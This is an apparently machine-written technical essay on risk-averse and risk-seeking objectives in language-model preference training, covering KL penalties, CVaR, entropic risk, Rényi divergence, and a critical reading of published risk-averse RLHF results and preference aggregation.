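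Suppose one starting model always gives a response with reward 1, and another gives responses with rewards of 0 and 2 equally often. At β = 2, the first is worth 1 after optimal training and the second is worth 1.240, because training can improve a model only when its responses differ in reward. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect deliberately. It scores a policy by the best reward the policy could reach after a penalized deviation, so that agents learning to cooperate do not give up too early on joint actions that their partners have not yet mastered.

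#### Other penalties

Other ways of limiting the distance from the reference lead to other risk measures. A φ-divergence is E_ref[φ(π/π_ref)], for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. To maximize expected reward minus β times this divergence, introduce a multiplier b for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. One can then choose the ratio π/π_ref separately for each response. The best contribution from a response is β φ*((r − b)/β), where φ*(s) is the maximum of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. The best value overall is therefore

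min over b of { b + β E_ref[φ*((r − b)/β)] },

which is a risk-seeking optimized certainty equivalent. The examples in the table use β = 2 for the two divergence penalties and α = 1/2 for the cap.

| Limit on leaving the reference | Best value | Optimal policy | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| β times KL | Risk-seeking entropic value, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] | π_ref exp(r/β)/Z | 1.163, from (0.186, 0.307, 0.506) |
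| π/π_ref at most 1/α | Upper-tail CVaR of the reference | The reference's best α-fraction, scaled up by 1/α | 1.667, from (0, 0.333, 0.667) |
| β times the divergence with φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 | Mean + variance/(2β), if no reward is more than β below the mean | π_ref (1 + (r − mean)/β) | 1.167, from (0.167, 0.333, 0.5) |
| β times a general φ-divergence | Risk-seeking optimized certainty equivalent | π_ref times the derivative of φ* at (r − b*)/β | |

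Drawing n responses and keeping the best makes no response more than n times as likely, so this procedure satisfies the cap with α = 1/n. Its expected reward therefore cannot exceed the upper-tail CVaR at level 1/n. In the running example with n = 2, the expected reward is 1.444 and the CVaR is 1.667.

Penalizing an adversary by 1/λ times the divergence gives the risk-averse versions, with utility function u(s) = −φ*(−λs)/λ. For KL this is exponential utility, and for the cap it is min(s, 0)/α, the function used above for CVaR.

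### An adversary who tilts the trained policy

None of this has made the trained policy risk-averse, since the risk measure so far applies to the reference. For a risk-averse objective, the adversary must act on the policy's own outputs. With entropic risk and the KL penalty outside, the problem is

max over π of min over Q of { E_Q[r] + KL(Q‖π)/λ − β KL(π‖π_ref) }.

The policy incurs a penalty with weight β for moving away from the reference, and the adversary then incurs a penalty with weight 1/λ for moving away from the policy. With CVaR, the adversary incurs no penalty but can only discard the best 1 − α fraction of the outputs and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

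In the running example with λ = 1 and β = 2, the optimal policy and the adversary's reply are as follows.

| Response | Policy π | Adversary's Q | Ratio Q/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.141 | 0.414 | 2.94 |
| Middling | 0.357 | 0.386 | 1.08 |
| Good | 0.502 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

The ratio in the last column is also the slope of the implied reward. If the reward of one response rises by a small δ, then ρ rises by Q(y)δ in the dual formula, because Q is already the minimizer and a slight change in it has no first-order effect. In the benchmark formula for optimized certainty equivalents, ρ rises by π(y)u′(r(y) − b*)δ. Equating the two gives Q(y)/π(y) = u′(r(y) − b*). The implied reward is therefore steeper where the adversary puts more weight relative to π. Under CVaR, the adversary removes all weight above the threshold, so the implied reward is flat there.

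Published robust versions of DPO often let the adversary change something other than the distribution of responses to a prompt. The robust DPO loss in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers shifts in the distribution of prompts, within a fixed distance of the training distribution. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses noise in annotators' choices, arguing that people are inconsistent and that more data will not fix this. Neither approach gives extra weight to a policy's rare bad responses to a fixed prompt.

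### Why the order of the moves matters

Swapping the maximum and the minimum changes the value here, although in many two-player problems it does not. In the running example, the max–min value is 0.861, but the min–max value is infinite. If the adversary must choose Q first, the policy can assign arbitrarily small probability to a response that has positive probability under Q. KL(Q‖π) then grows without limit, while the policy's own penalty never exceeds 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197, so the inner maximum is infinite for every Q. With CVaR, the policy can likewise make any fixed Q violate the cap.

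The usual theorems for swapping the maximum over π and the minimum over Q require the objective to be concave in π when Q is fixed. But KL(Q‖π) enters with a plus sign and is convex in π, the same convexity that gave the risk-averse objectives several local maxima. One therefore cannot find the worst distribution first and then train a policy against it. Searching over the benchmark b avoids this problem by solving for the adversary's reply in advance, which leaves two maximizations, over π and over b.

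The difficulty arises because the adversary's penalty depends on the policy itself. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies players who fear changes in their opponents' actions. There the adversary is penalized for departing from the opponents' strategies, which a player's own choice does not affect. With those strategies held fixed, the player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own policy, so the order of maximization and minimization can be swapped.

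For a risk-seeking objective, a helper replaces the adversary, and we maximize E_Q[r] − KL(Q‖π)/γ − β KL(π‖π_ref) over both Q and π. This expression is jointly concave in Q and π, which also explains why risk-seeking objectives have only one solution.

### A price or a budget for the adversary

One can replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the adversary's choice of Q, KL(Q‖π) ≤ ε. Dommel and Pichler (2020) analyze risk measures of this kind in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*. The worst-case Q still has the exponential form, but the λ that makes KL(Q‖π) equal ε depends on the policy and has to be found along with the benchmark. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as the softer version, in which one chooses λ beforehand.

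With a budget of log 2, the adversary in the running example can lower the mean reward under the uniform reference policy from 1 to 0.132, using λ ≈ 2.12. If all rewards double, this λ halves and the lowered mean doubles. Chouzenoux and colleagues remark that the budget form is coherent, while the penalty form is only convex. The budget form may suit a developer who does not trust the scale of a reward model, whereas the penalty form keeps the same risk aversion for all prompts.

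With a budget of ε, the adversary can also keep only the worst fraction exp(−ε) of the outputs, because this uses the whole budget. The value is therefore at most the CVaR at α = exp(−ε). For a budget of log 2, α is 1/2 and the CVaR is 1/3.

Setting a fixed limit ε on the adversary's KL divergence also shares a defect with CVaR. If the worst response has probability p, putting all the weight on it gives a divergence of log(1/p), which is within the limit whenever p is at least exp(−ε). The value then equals the worst reward, regardless of the exact value of p. In the two-response example, a limit of log 10 produces the same plateau as CVaR at α = 0.1, and gradient ascent from the reference policy again makes no progress. Using a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a limit avoids the plateau, but not the local maxima described earlier.

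### KL regularization as robustness to reward errors

A separate line of work keeps the ordinary KL-penalized objective and has the adversary change the rewards. Suppose the true reward is r − Δ, so that Δ(y) is the amount by which the training reward overestimates response y. The formula for the best KL-penalized value, applied to Δ, gives for any policy

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

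If E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1, the last term is zero or negative, so the expected true reward is at least the policy's training score, J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref). In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues prove this guarantee for KL and for a wider family of divergences. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) contains an early version of the idea, which rewrites the KL term as a minimum over costs that an adversary imposes.

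The worst Δ in this set is β log(π/π_ref), which is the policy's implied reward in DPO. In the running example it is (−1.163, −0.163, 0.837). Subtracting it from the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 leaves 1.163 for every response. Brekelmans and colleagues call this property of the optimal policy indifference, since the worst perturbation leaves no response with a higher reward than another.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that the optimum of any concave objective is also an optimal policy for a worst-case reward. The proof relies on concavity to swap the maximum and minimum, so it does not cover the risk-averse objectives above, which are not concave. For the KL penalty, the result is also not very informative. In the running example, the worst-case reward is 1.163 everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it.

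#### Entropy and KL give different guarantees

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. With a finite number of responses, this bonus differs from a KL penalty toward the uniform policy only by a constant. They prove that the resulting objective equals the worst case over a set of rewards, but state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on.

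Brekelmans and colleagues trace this odd result to the constant. In the running example, the entropy version adds 2 log 3 to the objective, so the worst-case reward is 3.361 for every response, which is higher than any true reward. The guarantee then covers only cases where rewards turn out better than expected, and it excludes the original rewards. The KL version has the same optimal policy, but its guarantee is more useful because it covers the original rewards and some decreases.

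The constant also led Eysenbach and Levine to suggest that stronger regularization might reduce robustness. With the KL version, a larger β always enlarges the set of reward errors that the guarantee covers, but the guaranteed reward falls, from 1.163 at β = 2 to 1.033 at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the policy becomes the reference policy, and the guarantee is only that the policy's average reward is at least 1 whenever the average error under the reference is not positive.

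#### Which errors the guarantee covers

Under the condition E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, the training reward can overestimate one response only if it underestimates another. If it overestimates only the good response, by 1, the condition fails. The inequality still gives a bound, but the guaranteed reward drops by 0.392, from 1.163 to 0.772. The Gibbs policy's actual reward is 0.814.

The bound is much tighter for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose a reward model overestimates a one-in-a-million response by 20 points. A policy trained without a penalty might give that response every time, but with the penalty at β = 2, the expected true reward can fall short of J(π) by at most 0.044. This protection runs out as the error approaches 2 log 10⁶ ≈ 27.6. I think this is the strongest practical case for the robustness reading, since reward models are probably least reliable on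 text unlike their training data.

### Why this does not protect against bad responses

The guarantee concerns the average true reward, and even a reliable average can hide rare failures. For example, suppose four responses have rewards 0, 4, 5 and 9, and the reference policy is uniform. One policy gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a mean reward of 4.5 and the same KL divergence from the reference, so the KL-penalized objective has the same value for both at every β. But the second policy gives the worst response four times as often, and its entropic risk at λ = 1 is 0.91, compared with 2.21 for the first.

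The two kinds of adversary also have opposite effects on the policy. An adversary who tilts the outputs makes bad responses more frequent, so the policy has to avoid them. An adversary who changes the rewards makes good responses worth less and bad ones worth more, so the policy hedges by keeping some bad responses. In a grid-world example from Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the worst-case change to the rewards lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises it for moving toward the water.

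Stronger regularization therefore tends to produce more bad responses when the reference policy produces many. In the running example, the Gibbs policy gives the bad response 1.6% of the time at β = 0.5, 18.6% at β = 2 and 30.1% at β = 10. If the reference policy is already safe, a larger β helps keep the trained policy safe by keeping it close to the reference.

Eysenbach and Levine's robot experiment shows how spreading out probability can make a policy more robust to changes in its environment. They trained a robot to push a puck to a goal and then added an obstacle. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularized policy used many routes, and some still worked, though others failed. To guarantee robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine also replace the reward with a pessimistic one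 based on its logarithm. Because the logarithm is concave, this adds something close to ordinary risk aversion.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) appears to contradict Brekelmans and colleagues about β, since it recommends a smaller β when there is more noise. It links β to a KL budget η through

β = √( Var_ref(r) / (2η) ),

so a larger budget means a smaller β. The budget here belongs to the policy, which uses it to search for better responses, and the noise is in the model from which DPO starts. In an experiment with a starting model trained entirely on low-quality data, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. It makes sense to move further from a poor reference. Brekelmans and colleagues consider a wrong reward, which is a reason to stay closer, so the two recommendations are compatible.

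The formula is an approximation for small budgets, although the paper states it as exact. In the running example, the Gibbs policy at β = 2 uses a budget of 0.078, for which the formula gives β = 2.06. At β = 0.5 the budget is 0.658, and the formula gives β = 0.71.

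## When the KL penalty is inside the risk measure

So far, the KL penalty has stayed outside the risk functional. Moving it inside means measuring the risk of the regularized return,

G(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with y drawn from π,

and maximizing ρ(G). Liu and colleagues attribute their CVaR version of this objective to Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. It looks like a small change, but it has a large effect. If each response has a fixed reward and the policy can be any distribution, the Gibbs policy is optimal at every level of risk aversion, so the choice of α or λ makes no difference to the ideal policy.

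### Why the Gibbs policy stays optimal

The Gibbs formula gives r(y) = β log(π_G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into G cancels π_ref:

G(y) = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_G(y)).

The mean of G is therefore β log Z − β KL(π‖π_G), as in the background section. Now suppose that ρ never exceeds the mean and leaves constants unchanged. Then for any policy

ρ(G) ≤ E[G] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_G) ≤ β log Z.

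Under the Gibbs policy π_G, the logarithm in G is zero for every response, so G is the constant β log Z, and ρ(G) = β log Z. Any other policy does strictly worse because its KL divergence from π_G is positive.

Lower-tail CVaR, entropic risk with λ > 0 and mean–variance all meet the two conditions, as does every optimized certainty equivalent with a utility function of the kind defined earlier. In each case the optimal policy's implied reward is the true reward plus a constant, as in ordinary DPO.

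The running example with β = 2 shows what CVaR of G rewards:

| Policy | G, bad | G, middling | G, good | CVaR of G at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.333 |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1.386 | 1 | 1.189 | 1.063 |
| Gibbs | 1.163 | 1.163 | 1.163 | 1.163 |
| Optimal for CVaR with KL outside | 2.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

In the last row, the policy gives the good response 66.5% of the time, and that response has the lowest return. A response has a low G when the policy produces it more often than the Gibbs policy does, whether its reward is high or low. The objective therefore guards against overproducing any response relative to π_G, rather than against bad responses as such. At β = 10, the Gibbs policy gives the bad response 30.1% of the time, yet it still has a higher CVaR of G than every other policy, even at α = 0.01.

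The result does not extend to upper-tail CVaR, which exceeds the mean. The best half of G averages 1.255 under the policy (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), compared with 1.163 under the Gibbs policy.

Putting the penalty inside the risk measure also removes the traps described in earlier sections. For an optimized certainty equivalent with an increasing utility function, the objective is concave in π when the benchmark b is held at its best value for the current policy. By Jensen's inequality, the Gibbs policy π_G scores at least as well as the current policy at the same b, so moving probability directly toward π_G raises the objective from any starting policy. In the two-response CVaR example with α = 0.1 and β = 1.4, gradient ascent on the KL-outside objective stayed at the reference policy. With the penalty inside, lowering the bad response's probability from 50% to 40% raises the objective from 0 to 0.31.

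### Pooling risk over prompts

If the tail covers a whole batch of prompts, G also varies because some prompts are harder than others. Under the Gibbs policy, G equals β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt x. The policy is still optimal for any optimized certainty equivalent with an increasing u. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each prompt's returns with their average never lowers ρ. That average is at most β log Z(x), and raising a return never lowers ρ.

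The same argument applies to every risk functional that depends only on the distribution of returns, never falls when returns rise, and never penalizes diversification. Shuffling the returns among equally likely responses to a prompt leaves their distribution unchanged, and averaging over all the shuffles gives the prompt's mean return. The argument can fail for mean–variance, which can fall when returns rise. A worse policy on an easy prompt may score higher because it brings that prompt's return closer to the others.

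The Gibbs policy stays optimal under pooled CVaR, but it may no longer be the only optimum. Suppose a second prompt is equally common and has the same three responses, each with a reward 10 points higher. At α = 1/2, the first prompt alone makes up the worst half. The policy can therefore stay at the reference on the second prompt, with returns of 10, 11 and 12, without lowering the objective. The Bradley–Terry model does not determine this 10-point difference between prompts. With a reward model learned from comparisons, pooled CVaR may therefore train the policy on some prompts and neglect others for reasons the preference data do not support.

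### Entropic risk and Rényi divergence

For entropic risk, we can calculate exactly how much each policy falls short. Substituting the expression for G gives

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)] = β log Z − (1/λ) log Σ_y π(y) (π(y)/π_G(y))^(λβ).

The last sum appears in the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an order a:

D_a(π‖π_G) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σ_y π(y)^a π_G(y)^(1−a).

The KL divergence is the limit as a approaches 1. Setting a = 1 + λβ gives

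objective = β log Z − β D_{1+λβ}(π‖π_G).

Risk aversion therefore leaves π_G optimal and changes only how strongly the objective penalizes departures from it. With β = 2 and λ = 1, the Rényi order a = 1 + λβ is 3, and the reference policy falls short of the maximum by 0.472, compared with 0.163 under the mean. For policies close to π_G, the Rényi divergence is about a times the KL divergence, so the shortfall is about a times as large as under the mean. The policy (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), for example, falls short by 0.0130 instead of 0.0044. As λ grows, the objective depends increasingly on the response that the policy overproduces most relative to π_G.

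The identity also holds for negative λ, which makes the objective risk-seeking. As long as λ > −1/β, the order is positive and the Gibbs policy remains the unique optimum. At λ = −1/β, every policy that gives all responses some probability scores exactly β log Z. When λ < −1/β, no policy is optimal, because making a response rarer raises its return enough that the score grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero.

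Ito and Kashima's *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* gives a more general version of this result from control theory. In their framework, a controller tries to match a target distribution that makes low-cost action sequences more probable. Earlier work measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which leads to ordinary entropy-regularized control. Ito and Kashima use Rényi divergence of order 1 + η and show that this is the same as risk-sensitive control with exponential utility, where the cost includes the log-probability of each action. Their setup corresponds to the one here when η = λβ and the cost is −r/β − log π_ref.

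Ito and Kashima also prove that when the dynamics are deterministic, the risk-neutral optimal policy is optimal for every η above −1. Text generation fits this condition, because the next state is the current text plus one token. They point out that the result is not obvious, because the policy's random choices still make the outcome uncertain, and one would normally expect risk aversion to matter then. The condition fails if a model calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply in the middle of an episode. Risk aversion then affects the optimal policy through uncertainty that the policy does not control.

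A second version replaces the log-probability with Rényi entropy of order 1 − η. For a single decision, this penalty sits outside the risk functional, yet the optimal policy is again the risk-neutral one. The double exponential found earlier for entropic risk therefore comes from combining exponential utility with a KL penalty outside it. A Rényi penalty of the matching order would have cancelled the effect of risk aversion. Over several steps, however, the optimal policy does depend on η.

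### How the published methods choose the tail

The invariance result applies to a training method only if the method selects its tail by G. A method that ranks responses by raw reward and subtracts the KL penalty afterward optimizes a different objective.

Liu and colleagues use G. During training, the model receives an α for each prompt, drawn at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A small second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. In each round, the algorithm samples 32 responses to each of 8 prompts, computes G for each response, and updates the model to raise the value of the CVaR formula from the background section, with η in place of b.

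Because G depends on the policy, the gradient has an extra term, −β/α, for every response with G at or below η. In ordinary KL-penalized training the corresponding term averages to zero and can be dropped, but here it has to be kept. It moves the policy when all the returns in the tail are equal.

The result applies fully to this objective. Liu and colleagues define a "risk frontier", the best achievable value at each α, and prove that a model trained on a few values of α does nearly as well at the values in between. With an unrestricted policy, that frontier is a horizontal line at the average of β log Z(x), and one policy reaches it at every α, so the model would not need α as an input.

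Risk-Averse RLHF uses a different method from the one attributed to it. Chaudhary and colleagues generate one response for each prompt in a batch, score the responses with a reward model, and keep those with the lowest scores. They then train on these responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using KL-penalized rewards. In a checklist at the end of the paper, they say that they measure risk on the regularized reward, but the algorithm they describe ranks responses by the reward model's score alone.

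When the tail is selected by raw reward, α changes the optimal policy. An idealized version with a single prompt averages G over the half of the responses with the lowest raw rewards. In the running example, its optimal policy is (0.120, 0.198, 0.681), compared with (0.186, 0.307, 0.506) for the Gibbs policy. The KL penalty doesn't apply to responses outside the tail, so the policy can produce the good response more often with a smaller penalty.

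### What the experiments measured

Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews positively and toxic comments harmlessly, and repeated the film task with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their tail scores are averages over the prompts with the worst scores, so they measure performance on difficult prompts rather than rare bad responses to a given prompt. On film reviews with GPT-2, their method's tail score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37 over three training runs. On one set of toxic comments, the scores were 2.06 and 1.69, with much smaller standard deviations.

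The average reward over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 with GPT-J on film reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 with GPT-2 on another toxicity dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. Both comparisons use one training run. The higher averages are good for the method but odd for a risk-averse objective, which should trade some average reward for a better tail. In a separate test, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, from 46.3 to 48.6. A lower β would probably have much the same effect.

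The method may be changing β. During training, a controller adjusts β to keep the KL divergence, measured only on the selected tail, near a target of 6. Runs with different α can therefore end with different values of β, and the Gibbs policy depends on β. The runs also trained only briefly at their stated risk level, because the algorithm narrows the tail gradually, as Greenberg and colleagues do. In the film task, it used the final α for only about 10 of 194 rounds.

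Liu and colleagues compared their single adjustable model with Risk-Averse RLHF models trained at fixed levels of α. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and averaged the lowest raw rewards, so they trained on CVaR of G but evaluated CVaR of r. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, their smallest model, where higher is better. The safety score comes from a model that rates harmfulness. The film score is a classifier's probability of positive sentiment, and the toxicity score is minus a classifier's probability of toxicity.

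| Model | Safety, worst 20% / 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% / 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Adjustable model, α set to match | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

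On safety and toxicity, the model trained at α = 0.1 beats the one trained at α = 0.9 even on the mean over the worst 80%, which is close to an ordinary average. Only the film task shows a real trade-off between caution and average performance.

The adjustable model's results also depended heavily on α. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.16 to 0.46 and still measured the worst 20%, the safety score fell from 8.55 to 6.12 and the film score from 0.66 to 0.50.

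Some of these figures have problems. For the model trained at α = 0.9, the worst 39 of 64 responses have an average film score of 0.69 and the worst 52 average 0.89, so the 13 additional responses would need to average 1.49. The film score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The results for the larger Pythia-2.8B are also hard to explain. For the untrained, prompted and fixed-α models, all 84 scores equal those of the 70M model plus a constant, which is 0.05 on safety, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. The fixed-α safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B are all 0.11 or 0.12 above those of the 70M model. Separately trained models should not differ so uniformly, so the larger models add little independent evidence until someone reproduces these results.

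### Where the differences between risk levels can come from

The exact optimum of the adjustable model's objective is the same for every α, so if the measured effect of α on that model is real, it must come from policies that fall short of the optimum.

One reason for falling short is that the model cannot represent the Gibbs policy. Suppose that in the running example a model is unable to tell the bad response from the good one and must give them equal probability. Its best policy then depends on the risk functional:

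| Objective applied to G | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 0.308 | 0.383 | 0.308 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |

Here risk aversion does make the bad response rarer, but it also makes the good one rarer. All three objectives have the same ideal policy, but which compromise comes closest to it depends on the objective. Something similar could happen in the experiments, because Liu and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only small additions, equal to about 1% of the 70M model's parameters.

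Stopping training early can produce the same kind of difference. At the reference policy, G equals r, so the tail of G initially consists of bad responses. Moving a little probability from the bad response to the good one raises the mean of G at a rate of 2 and its CVaR at α = 1/2 at a rate of 6. A risk-averse run therefore starts by reducing the probability of bad responses faster, and it will look more cautious if it stops before it and the risk-neutral run meet at the Gibbs policy. The convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, at a rate that depends on the number of rounds.

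The film scores suggest that the adjustable model stopped short of the Gibbs policy. At the model's β of 0.05, that policy raises the odds of a continuation scoring 1 over one scoring 0 by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. If a tenth of the original model's continuations of a prompt score at least 0.95, the worst fifth under the Gibbs policy would average at least 0.70 at every setting of α. The measured average at α = 0.46 was only 0.50.

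A comparison in the same paper comes close to testing whether the model needs to depend on α. The adjustable model combines several sets of trained weights, in proportions that depend on α and add up to 1. With one set, the proportion is always 1, so the model doesn't depend on α. Its safety scores on the worst 20% and 80% were 7.34 and 8.68, compared with 8.54 and 9.19 for five sets. But it also had a fifth as many trainable parameters, so we can't tell whether its scores were lower because it doesn't depend on α or because it has fewer parameters. Testing a version that doesn't depend on α but has as many trainable parameters as the five-set model would separate the two explanations.

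Another check needs no new training, because the algorithm already computes G for each sample. Under the Gibbs policy, G is the same for every response to a prompt. If G still varies widely within a prompt at the end of training, the policy has not reached the optimum, and changing α may still change its behavior. If the spread is close to zero, changing α should have almost no effect.

Selection by raw reward is another explanation for the results of Risk-Averse RLHF, because it changes the optimum itself. Those results therefore neither support nor contradict the invariance result. A developer who wants α to control how often a fully trained model gives bad responses should keep the KL penalty outside the risk measure, even though this creates local maxima.

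## When the reward of a given response is uncertain

So far, each response has had a fixed reward, but the reward R of a given response can also be random, because people disagree about it, the reward model's estimate is uncertain, or the same advice turns out well for one reader and badly for another. Risk aversion can then change the ideal policy even when the KL penalty is inside the risk functional, a case in which risk aversion has no effect if rewards are fixed.

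### The implied reward as a certainty equivalent

Entropic risk gives each response y the certainty equivalent

CE(y) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR) | y].

The simplest risk-averse objective averages these values over the policy's responses and subtracts the usual penalty, E[CE(Y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Since CE(y) is a fixed number for each response, this is the ordinary problem with CE in place of the reward, and its solution is

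π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(CE(y)/β) / Z.

The implied reward is CE(y) plus a constant. The same argument works for CVaR or any other risk functional applied to each response separately.

Applying entropic risk to the return with the KL penalty included leads to the same policy. The return is R − β log(π(Y)/π_ref(Y)), which varies with both the response and its reward. The penalty is constant for a given response, so averaging exp(−λR) over R first gives exp(−λCE(y)). The problem then reduces to the fixed-reward one with CE(y) as the reward, and its optimum is the Gibbs policy above.

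With the penalty outside, the same averaging leads back to the double exponential:

h(y) = −(1/λ) exp(−λ(CE(y) − c*)) + constant,

where c* is the certainty equivalent of the whole policy. The implied reward is then an increasing transformation of CE(y).

In the earlier case, the good response is worth 4 to half of readers and 0 to the other half. At λ = 1 its certainty equivalent is 0.675, which is less than the middling response's certain reward of 1. With β = 2 and the penalty inside, the good response's probability falls from 0.506 to 0.346, and the middling response becomes the most likely.

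If R is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−λR)] = exp(−λμ + λ²σ²/2), so

CE = μ − λσ²/2

exactly, and not only for small λ.

### Why pooled CVaR does not split

Entropic risk allows this averaging in stages because it depends on an ordinary expectation of exp(−λR). CVaR depends on a threshold, and when one pools the outcomes of all responses, they share the same threshold. With the KL penalty outside, the implied reward is

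h(y) = −(1/α) E[(t* − R)₊ | y] + constant,

the average shortfall of the response below the shared threshold t*, divided by α. A separate CVaR for each response would use a separate threshold for each.

Computing CVaR separately for each response can rank responses in the opposite order from computing it over pooled outcomes. Suppose response A always earns 1, B earns 3 for 90% of people and −10 for the rest, and C always earns −1. At α = 0.2, their separate CVaRs are 1, −3.5 and −1, so C ranks above B. When the outcomes are pooled, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best threshold is 1. C always falls short of it by 2, while B falls short by 11 a tenth of the time, an average of 1.1. The implied rewards are 0 for A, −5.5 for B and −10 for C. The pooled objective therefore makes B about 90 times as likely as C, whereas the separate CVaRs make C about 12 times as likely as B.

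### A response that most people like

Now keep only A and B, with λ = 1, β = 1 and an even reference policy. B has the higher mean, 1.7 against 1, but its certainty equivalent is

−log(0.9 e^(−3) + 0.1 e^(10)) = −7.70.

| Method | Implied reward of B minus that of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.70 | 0.668 |
| Certainty equivalent per response, or entropic risk with KL inside | −8.70 | 0.0002 |
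| Entropic risk with KL outside | about −5,990 | practically 0 |
| DPO, if each person picks the response they value more | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| DPO, if each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise | 1.34 | 0.793 |

This does not take extreme risk aversion. Any λ above about 0.072 puts the certainty equivalent of B below that of A.

Because 90% of people choose B, the implied reward gap is log 9. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, DPO therefore gives B a probability of 0.9, matching the choice rate. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this match as the ideal because it preserves minority preferences in proportion. That makes sense for a choice between coffee and tea, but here it means giving the response that badly hurts a tenth of people nine times out of ten. A smaller β makes this worse by raising B's probability,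 which reaches 98.8% at β = 0.5.

### What choice rates leave out

Suppose the minority's reward for B were 0 instead of −10. They would still choose A, and the choice rate would still be 90%. But the certainty equivalent of B would be 1.93, and its optimal probability 0.72 instead of 0.0002. No amount of data on which response people pick can distinguish these two cases. (With Bradley–Terry noise the rates would differ slightly, but a small change in the size of the minority could hide the difference.)

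Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover even the order of average rewards from unlimited anonymous comparisons. Standard preference learning instead ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this result to any continuous model of choice. They also show that no method that minimizes an average loss can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between people.

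The error in the mean can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population in which every pair of responses splits the votes evenly, yet one response has a much higher average utility than the rest because a small minority values it highly and everyone else only slightly prefers the alternatives. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose with probability σ(10 × difference in utility), that response's average utility is about five times that of the others.

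One can recover the order of the means with an extra assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. The majority's choice then agrees with the average, so the paper replaces the usual logistic loss with one that counts only whether the model predicts the chosen response. With simulated people calibrated to real ones, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry assumption excludes responses with lopsided rewards, like B, and the method does not estimate the spread.

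#### Repeated questions to the same person

More informative data can help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 split could come from people who are individually undecided, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who would rather not choose. Asking the same person twice separates the first two cases, and allowing abstentions reveals the third. In the example with A and B, the disagreement is persistent, because two different people disagree 18% of the time while a person who always picks the response they value more never disagrees with themselves.

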